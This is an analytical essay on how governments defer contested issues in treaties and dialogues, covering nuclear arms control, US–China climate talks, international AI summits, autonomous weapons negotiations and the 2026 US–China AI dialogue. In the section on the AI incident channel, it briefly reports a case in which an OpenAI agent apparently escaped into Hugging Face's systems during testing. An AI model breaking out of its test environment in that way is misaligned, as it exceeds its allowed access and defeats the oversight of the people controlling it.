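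Nuclear arms control offers two earlier tests of expiry. START I, between Washington and Moscow, expired in December 2009. The two governments had begun negotiating a replacement that spring and signed New START in April 2010. New START then expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and later rejected further talks, citing American support for Ukraine, according to Wasil and colleagues. Both governments had said they would keep to the treaty's limits even after Russia suspended its participation, and Moscow proposed observing them for another year after expiry. So an agreement can end even when both sides see some value in it, although New START was only partly working without inspections.

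### Which features have worked

Clauses that fix a starting date have a good record of getting governments to meet. The WTO farm talks began in 2000 despite the failure in Seattle, and NPT members still hold their reviews. But neither clause has led governments to settle the issue they postponed.

The risk of losing an agreement has sometimes led to more progress. In 1995 the United States badly wanted to make the NPT permanent, so countries that wanted a test ban could withhold their support. In 2009 Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep limits and inspections. In each case, the governments that had to make concessions wanted the agreement to continue and were already willing to negotiate. The deadline probably made them move faster, but it's hard to show that it changed what they wanted.

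No government has yet faced the automatic expiry of a large multilateral agreement because one postponed issue remained unsettled. The fisheries deadline will be the first such test in the WTO, unless members extend the agreement in 2029 for a year or two. If they keep extending it, the expiry clause will become another renewable truce, which any one member could end by refusing the next extension.

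## Whether a separate track survives the disputes around it

A review or sunset clause can bring governments back to a postponed issue, but it cannot keep them cooperating when they fall out over something else. Negotiators who set an issue aside assume they can protect the rest of their cooperation from other disputes, an approach diplomats call compartmentalisation. The United States openly tried this with China on climate change, but Beijing rejected the idea from the start.

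### Climate as a standalone subject

In January 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, called climate "a critical standalone issue" in a briefing (White House, 2021). He named several disputes with China, including theft of intellectual property and the South China Sea, and said Washington would never trade any of them for progress on climate. He was partly reassuring Americans who feared he would make concessions elsewhere to get a climate deal.

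The next day, a Chinese spokesman replied that cooperation in specific areas depended on relations as a whole, unlike flowers that bloom in a greenhouse in winter, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*. In March, when asked whether he could keep climate apart from the two countries' rivalry, Kerry acknowledged that "perhaps not all of it" could be reconciled, S&P Global reported. That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him that Washington hoped to make climate an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 2 September 2021*.

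The two governments still reached an agreement at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. They planned a working group on climate action that would begin meeting in the first half of 2022, as E3G's *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* explains. They also planned a meeting on measuring and reducing methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. China promised a national methane plan before the next annual conference, according to Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation*.

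In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China's foreign ministry listed eight responses in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including drugs, crime and climate change. None of the eight subjects had anything to do with the visit. According to The Diplomat's *China suspends military dialogues, climate change talks with US* (2022), Beijing chose subjects that were top priorities for the Biden administration.

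### What stopped and what continued

Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali that November, and Kerry spent several days in Beijing in July 2023. In the joint Sunnylands Statement of November 2023, the two governments agreed to start the working group, about 17 months after the date set in Glasgow for its first meeting. China published its methane plan the same month, a year late and without an overall target for cutting emissions. The suspension can't explain all of this delay, because the working group was already behind schedule when Pelosi landed in Taiwan.

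Some cooperation continued during the break. A Chinese spokesman said China would stay active in international climate talks (CGTN, 2022), and both countries attended that year's UN conference. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for years. Tsinghua University quoted Yvo de Boer, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, as saying that their close relationship allowed an informal dialogue to continue and helped restore the formal one.

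Domestic policy depended even less on the talks. Eleven days after the suspension, Biden signed the largest climate law in American history. In 2023 China installed more than twice as much solar power as in 2022. So the break probably added little to emissions, though this also suggests that the talks had achieved less than their supporters hoped. The talks mattered more for agreements among many countries. At Sunnylands the two governments backed a goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and a month later the UN conference in Dubai adopted it.

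The climate talks recovered from the Taiwan crisis, but the United States dropped them after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Compartmentalisation does not protect talks when a government no longer wants to cooperate on the issue itself.

### A crisis call that Beijing declined

A separate track is supposed to be most useful during a crisis. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying and Beijing said was a civilian airship. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined, according to the South China Morning Post. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out that the Pentagon tried to use the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The link could work only if someone in Beijing was willing to take the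 call.

China's defence ministry said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023). Washington saw the line as a tool for when relations were bad, but Beijing treated the call as something the other side had to earn. Kimmel warns that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way. That risk would also apply to the channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

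The refusal did little damage, because the balloon had already been shot down and nobody expected a war over it. Diplomats also kept talking, and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met Wang Yi in Munich two weeks later. But the day before the shootdown, Blinken had postponed a visit to Beijing, so Washington had also let the balloon interrupt other business. Military contacts took longer to restore than the climate talks. Of the three channels Beijing had cancelled over Taiwan, the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, the meetings on safety at sea in April, and the talks between regional commanders in September.

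### Nuclear talks during other conflicts

Washington and Moscow kept nuclear arms talks separate from their other disputes for much longer. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. American bombs had already damaged Soviet merchant ships at Haiphong. Nixon was due in Moscow two weeks later. He thought the Soviet leadership might cancel the visit and considered cancelling first, but neither side did. On 26 May he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements limiting missiles and missile defences.

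Both leaders had strong reasons to protect the talks, even while the United States was bombing a Soviet ally. Nixon was running for re-election as a peacemaker. Brezhnev had made better relations with the West his own policy, and West Germany's parliament was about to vote on a treaty that accepted Europe's post-war borders. Nixon had also visited Beijing in February, so if Moscow cancelled, it risked pushing its two main rivals closer together.

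SALT II, by contrast, was never ratified. Brezhnev and President Carter signed it in June 1979, but it needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted. The treaty was already in trouble. A week before the invasion, ten members of the Senate's armed services committee had backed a report against it, while the other seven abstained. The treaty might have failed even without the invasion, but the wait for ratification left time for an outside crisis to stop it.

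New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is a closer comparison because it went through two crises over Ukraine. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments suspended much of their cooperation with Moscow, but the United States and Russia kept inspecting each other's bases, and both met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline.

New START fared worse after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington broke off a separate dialogue on strategic stability (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and said Russia would not return until Washington ended its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending the required data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).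 Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also blames problems with how the parties carried out the treaty (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*, 2026).

Russia mostly kept to the treaty's limits. American officials found no large-scale breach, though they thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. Each side mainly lost information about the other. According to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty had allowed 18 inspections a year and required data exchanges every six months. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

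In 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, objected to compartmentalisation in much the same terms as Wang Yi, complaining that Washington singled out the subjects it cared about and excluded those that mattered to Russia. He had a point, since a government that proposes a separate track usually also proposes what it covers. The positions were reversed in 1969, when Nixon tried to make progress on arms control depend on Soviet help in Vietnam and Moscow resisted. Governments seem to favour separation when they want agreement on the subject under discussion, and linkage when they want something else.

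### What has replaced New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Trump had called Moscow's offer to observe the limits for another year a good idea, but his government never formally answered it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

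An issue that New START had set aside also returned. The treaty covered long-range weapons but left out shorter-range tactical ones, of which Russia has many more. The American undersecretary for arms control called this an "intolerable disadvantage" when explaining why Washington wanted a different treaty. He also wanted to address China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks for now. Washington knew about the tactical weapons when it signed the treaty in 2010 and extended it in 2021, so those weapons better explain why it wanted a new treaty than why it did not accept a temporary freeze while negotiating one.

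On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limits, and their declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small change, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", because the five recognised nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

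So far, a conditional Russian promise and a plan to talk have replaced the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could onto existing missiles and bombers, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though it considers this highly unlikely.

### Why some tracks held

The table also includes an earlier case from May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and Beijing broke off several dialogues, including talks on joining the WTO.

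| Track | Outside event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Mining of North Vietnam's harbours, 1972 | Signed 18 days later |
| SALT II | Invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | Never ratified, main limits observed for years |
| China's WTO entry | Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999 | Four-month break, then a deal |
| New START | Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Inspections continued |
| New START | Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Data exchange ended, limits mostly observed until expiry |
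| US–China climate talks | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Three-month break, then a slow recovery |
| US–China nuclear talks | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | Stopped after one meeting |

Whether a separate track survives seems to depend most on how much the government that feels wronged wants the cooperation. Suppose a set of talks is worth 5 to Washington and 1 to Beijing. If Beijing suspends them, Washington loses 5 and Beijing loses only 1. If the talks are worth 5 to each side, suspending them hurts Beijing as much as Washington. Kerry may have been right to describe climate change as an existential threat, but in doing so he also showed Beijing what Washington would least like to lose.

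Beijing was more careful with cooperation it wanted. It returned to the WTO talks in September 1999 and reached an agreement with Washington that November. Three weeks after it suspended the climate talks in 2022, it signed an agreement giving American regulators access to the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without that agreement, well over a hundred of these companies risked being delisted.

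Leaders' personal stakes helped in 1972, and restarting the climate talks fifty years later took a meeting between leaders. Hindsight makes this factor easy to exaggerate, because anyone who knows that a summit went ahead can find reasons the leaders needed it. In 1972, at least, the American election and the West German vote were scheduled before the crisis began. Leaders' stakes can also work against a track, as they did by 2023, when Putin had far more at stake in the war in Ukraine than in exchanging data on missiles.

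Working-level routine has a weaker record of protecting a track from disputes. Regular inspections may have helped New START survive the Crimean crisis, and the seismologists who prepared the way for the test ban treaty kept meeting through some of the worst years of the Cold War. But Beijing cancelled the talks on safety at sea even though they had been running since 1998. Routine and personal contacts probably do more to help a track recover than to prevent a break.

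In several of these cases, governments stopped talking or inspecting but mostly kept to the agreed limits. Suspending a meeting costs almost nothing and makes headlines, while exceeding an arms limit costs money and may lead the other side to do the same. The United States and Russia had also planned their nuclear forces around New START's limits. An agreement that consists only of talks is therefore the easiest kind to suspend.

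Such interruptions weaken the case for a partial deal, but less than it first appears, because a full package would contain the same fragile part. In the earlier example, deferring the contested issue was worth 9.4 and insisting on a full package was worth 8. If interruptions reduced the value of the agreed part from 10 to 8.5, those values would fall to 7.9 and 7.7, and deferral would still be slightly better. Insisting on a full package protects the cooperation only if the package settles the dispute that would otherwise interrupt it. A package that settled trade and climate together, for example, would not have stopped Pelosi from flying to Taiwan.

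People who have worked through such breaks tend to be pessimistic. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups were small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and the former officials may have been judging recent US–China relations as much as the topics.

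## What multilateral AI agreements have left out

The former officials in Kimmel's survey were judging talks between two governments. Larger groups of countries have agreed on several texts about AI, mostly by leaving out military use and avoiding binding limits. Two researchers had openly argued for a similar tactic before the first summit declaration.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, where people agree on what to do but not on why, comes from Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who compared the ozone and climate treaties. For example, two people may want to protect an endangered species, one because it might yield a medicine and the other because she thinks it has a right to exist. They can support the same law without agreeing on the reason.

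Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this to a split between AI researchers who worked mainly on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worked mainly on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas feared that politicians would see the two camps as rival interest groups. They proposed that the camps suspend their disagreement wherever it was unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem was urgent. For example, both camps might want researchers to consider misuse before publishing, one because it was concerned about criminals using today's language models and the other because it was concerned about the open release of far more advanced systems. Stix and Maas also suggested cooperating on disinformation, tools for manipulating people, and military AI.

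They conceded that such an agreement could be brittle. If nobody has examined the reasons behind it, a change in the technology could unexpectedly make one side abandon it. It could also cut off a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties might agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", which would leave them with no usable policy and less reason to keep arguing.

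The division deepened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing. But in 2025 child safety groups, artists and people worried about extreme risks all opposed a proposal to block American states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. These opponents didn't have to agree on which state laws mattered most. This was the kind of cooperation Stix and Maas had in mind, though the opponents may not have known of their work.

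The people in Sunstein's example who want to protect species agree on what to do, whereas governments that leave autonomous weapons out of a declaration usually disagree about what to do about those weapons. The argument therefore supports a partial declaration only if the part that remains commits its signatories to something definite.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited it to frontier AI. British officials pointed out that international forums already covered other AI questions, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that critics were calling for a wider scope weeks before the summit. More than 100 organisations and individuals later signed a letter complaining that the summit had sidelined the people most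 affected by AI.

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention military use or export controls, sets no limits on AI development, and accepts that national approaches "may differ".

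These omissions probably helped persuade China to sign, a year after the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to it. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI risks, with a Chinese nominee on its advisory panel. But China did not join the arrangements for testing new models that Western governments and companies announced on the second day. The following May, it attended the ministerial meeting in Seoul but did not sign the statement by 27 countries and the EU on how to identify thresholds for severe risk.

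| Summit | United States | China | How the main text described the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Paris, 2025 | Refused | Signed | General aim of safe and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | "potential security aspects" |

In Paris, the French hosts widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and access to AI. About 60 countries signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Some British critics suspected that the government was simply following the United States, which it denied. If its stated reason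 was the real one, the statement lost a signatory by leaving out a difficult subject.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 drew wide support. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave an initial count of 88 countries and international organisations, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The word "safety" does not appear in the text, which describes the initiatives it mentions as voluntary or as reference material. The only specific problem it attributes to AI is growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

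Amba Kak, who co-directs the research group AI Now, told AFP that American support for the declaration showed it was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The American signature alone doesn't show that, since 89 other governments also signed. But the declaration comes close to the outcome Stix and Maas most wanted to avoid. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of countries tripled while the content shrank, so these summits don't show a shallow agreement deepening over time. The change of government in Washington in 2025 probably explains much of this. President Trump's officials had refused to sign even the mild Paris text, and they would probably have refused a stronger one in New Delhi.

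### UN bodies with no military mandate

Two resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 explicitly cover only non-military AI. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, which was adopted by consensus in March with more than 120 sponsors, including China. China drafted the second, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, which was adopted in July with the United States as a co-sponsor. The Chinese resolution also calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China could read as criticism of American chip controls even if the United States treated it as a platitude.

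In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Again it acted by consensus and excluded military AI. A month later, a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts at centralised global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. Excluding military AI may have made these bodies easier to create, but it did not keep US support once Washington objected to UN governance of AI in general.

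Unlike the seismologists who prepared the way for the test ban treaty, the AI panel has no mandate to study the military activity in dispute, even though armed forces and companies increasingly use the same underlying models. Governments could have created a second panel for military AI, but they have not.

### A binding treaty with exceptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with several exceptions:

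- National defence is outside the treaty.
- Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights.
- Each government may apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or address the risks by other means.

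The defence exception did not help to win agreement, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 already keeps it out of defence matters. The rule on companies was a compromise. American negotiators had wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a government chose to include them, while others wanted it to treat companies and public bodies alike. The compromise helped to get an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty. The rule matters a great deal for frontier AI, because private companies mostly develop it, and they test and use it internally before release. A government that took full advantage of the exceptions could join the treaty and change little about how those companies work.

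### Leaving out a country instead of an issue

Several governments took a different approach to testing AI models. In 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China was not a member. The institutes have since run joint tests on the same models, including in several languages, and found that small differences in method can change the results. (In 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name.)

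Leaving China out makes it easier to discuss sensitive tests, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. But the network cannot agree on common tests for all the leading developers without China, where several of them are based. The small treaties that Downs studied had strict terms, whereas this network has limited its membership without requiring members to test models or act on the results.

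If governments leave out an issue, they can still take it up together later, but a country they leave out can set up its own body. China founded a counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, and that July it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. It might have done both even as a member of the network. Still, each new body has its own staff and methods, which could make the bodies harder to combine later.

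### Autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

Military AI has had its own forums for longer than frontier AI has. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so opponents can obstruct agreement, as they can in the climate talks.

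In early September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia might prevent agreement in the convention's expert group. But the next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by the journalist Løvold (2026), calls the group's report heavily watered down.

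The larger test came at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold, who favours one, describes how the proposal changed in closed meetings at the end of the week:

| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
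| Overnight | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft the text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

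The ambassador has a point, since the group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument and it can now write the instrument. Agreed definitions could also be useful later, as the lists of chemicals were for the chemical weapons treaty. But governments have deferred the question that divided them most, and Russia and the United States can each veto a binding text in 2028 as easily as they could in 2026. The drafters will have to write rules without knowing whether they will be binding. Some governments may accept stricter wording because they expect it to be voluntary, and then refuse to make it binding.

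Nobody has agreed to stop building or using autonomous weapons in the meantime. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes their growing use in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for rules by 2026. They renewed the appeal this August, warning that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened, according to *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). As with multiple warheads, an army that has reorganised itself around a weapon will find it harder to give up than one still testing it.

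The majority could leave the convention's forum and negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a rough idea of how many might take part, although Jurist notes that the campaign's count includes states that are merely open to negotiating. This happened with landmines. After members of the convention agreed on weak limits in 1996, a group of countries led by Canada completed a total ban on anti-personnel mines within about 18 months. More than 160 countries eventually joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have withdrawn because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict and might embarrass some countries outside it, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the most advanced systems.

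### Voluntary summits on military AI

Autonomous weapons are only part of military AI. Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. The REAIM summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, cover this wider subject but have produced only voluntary texts.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. (The two governments have taken up a few military questions directly, including human control of nuclear weapons.)

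These summits avoided two of the usual obstacles to agreement. They had no consensus rule, so Russia could not block the others, and their texts were not binding. The United States and China still stayed away from the latest one, so the consensus rule cannot be the only obstacle to international rules on military AI.

### Did exclusion starve the military talks?

One worry about separate forums is that governments will put their time and prestige into the easier subject. Presidents and technology executives came to the AI summits, while the talks on autonomous weapons drew no comparable attendance. But those talks had been deadlocked for years before Bletchley, so the summits did not cause the deadlock. UN votes also give no sign that interest in the subject has collapsed. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, 164 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the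 first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. In October 2026 a similar resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes are a crude measure, since voting for a resolution commits a government to almost nothing.

Campaigners did not drift apart either. Stix and Maas cited the Future of Life Institute's work on military AI as an example of cooperation between people with different concerns. In November 2026 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, and Stop Killer Robots were still making the same complaint about delay, as Løvold reports, but their unity had little effect on Russia.

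Separating the issues probably took little leverage away from supporters of weapons rules. Austria and Mexico wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons but, unlike the farm exporters in the Uruguay Round, had nothing valuable to withhold at the AI summits. The declarations opened no markets and imposed no duties, so a threat not to sign would have put little pressure on the United States or Russia, and Russia wasn't at Bletchley. If the hosts had insisted on including weapons, they would probably have lost China or the United States, or ended up with a sentence too vague to matter.

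There is not much evidence that exclusion helped the military talks either. A separate forum could let arms control specialists work without settling every question about civilian AI, and this may have helped produce the September definition. But the expert group existed long before any summit declaration excluded military use, so it would probably have done the same work without the exclusion.

The exclusions have done more harm in the gaps between forums. The UN's scientific panel does not cover military systems, the CCW talks cover weapons that attack without human intervention, and the REAIM texts are voluntary. A system that recommends hundreds of targets a day to an officer with little time to check them could fall outside all the binding rules now under discussion, although the existing laws of war still apply to the officer. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the Security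 Council in November that no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond the limits of human control. This principle is broader than the one governments in Geneva will spend the next two years drafting rules for, and no forum yet has the job of turning it into binding law.

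## The US–China AI dialogue and the subjects kept off its agenda

Neither the United States nor China signed the voluntary text on military AI in A Coruña in February 2026, but the two governments have discussed human control of weapons with each other as part of wider talks on AI risks. They have mostly kept the chip dispute out of those talks. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, officials held only two publicly reported rounds on AI, and the presidents held the other discussions at summits.

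### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American technical team. But the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted, Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the exchanges more politely, as "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

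Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with this statement. MacCarthy and Schonander consider it a more modest achievement, because they think each government already saw this restraint as in its own interest and the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to say so.

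The statement came despite the chip dispute but did not ease it. Sixteen days later, Washington tightened its controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and China responded by banning exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics.

The governments never scheduled a second round after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. A new AI model revived the idea. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies could develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from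 China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The governments left chips out of the dialogue they announced, but the presidents probably discussed them. According to Fudan University, the US trade representative told Bloomberg TV that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first told reporters that Nvidia's H200, a powerful but second-tier AI chip, had not come up, but then said that it had and that "something could happen on that".

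### AI safety joins the trade talks

Bessent had expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Officials discussed AI in September during their regular trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent, who leads for Washington on trade, used the same weekend to work on a channel for AI incidents, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

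Most supporters of the talks had a different separation in mind. Kimmel argued that export controls were already a subject for economic channels and should stay there, but in September AI safety went into the economic channel too. Having the Treasury secretary in charge gives AI safety a senior sponsor. It also means that the same people discuss AI incidents and bargain over tariffs, and they could easily trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

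A few days later, at the Washington summit, the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text put it "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's English text still called it AI.

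Berkowitz points out that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other. They could disagree over a case like the recent one Xiao (2026) describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Beijing might well want to hear about such an escape, but Washington could reasonably regard it as a domestic matter because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies.

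### The missing November round

Chinese officials apparently intended to deal with these details in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media account 玉渊谭天, described the plans, citing a Chinese participant in the negotiations who said that time had been very short in September. The governments could first agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The article also called for more countries to have a say in governing AI, but did not mention chips.

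Bessent's plans overlapped with these. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

But neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round had taken place. According to Beijing Daily, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and at what level, and the spokesperson told him to ask the responsible department. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, had a caption that still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

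The White House could perhaps count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the promised exchange. But that meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and other subjects, so the presidents can't have settled how to grade risks or report incidents. The Board of Trade did hold its first meeting, by video on 13 November, Ng reports.

If the AI round slipped, nobody has said why. The new American chip rules released on 16 November might have discouraged Beijing. Officials may also have been busy with the summit, or not ready. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs and the trade truce will leave them less time for AI.

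### What the presidents agreed about military AI

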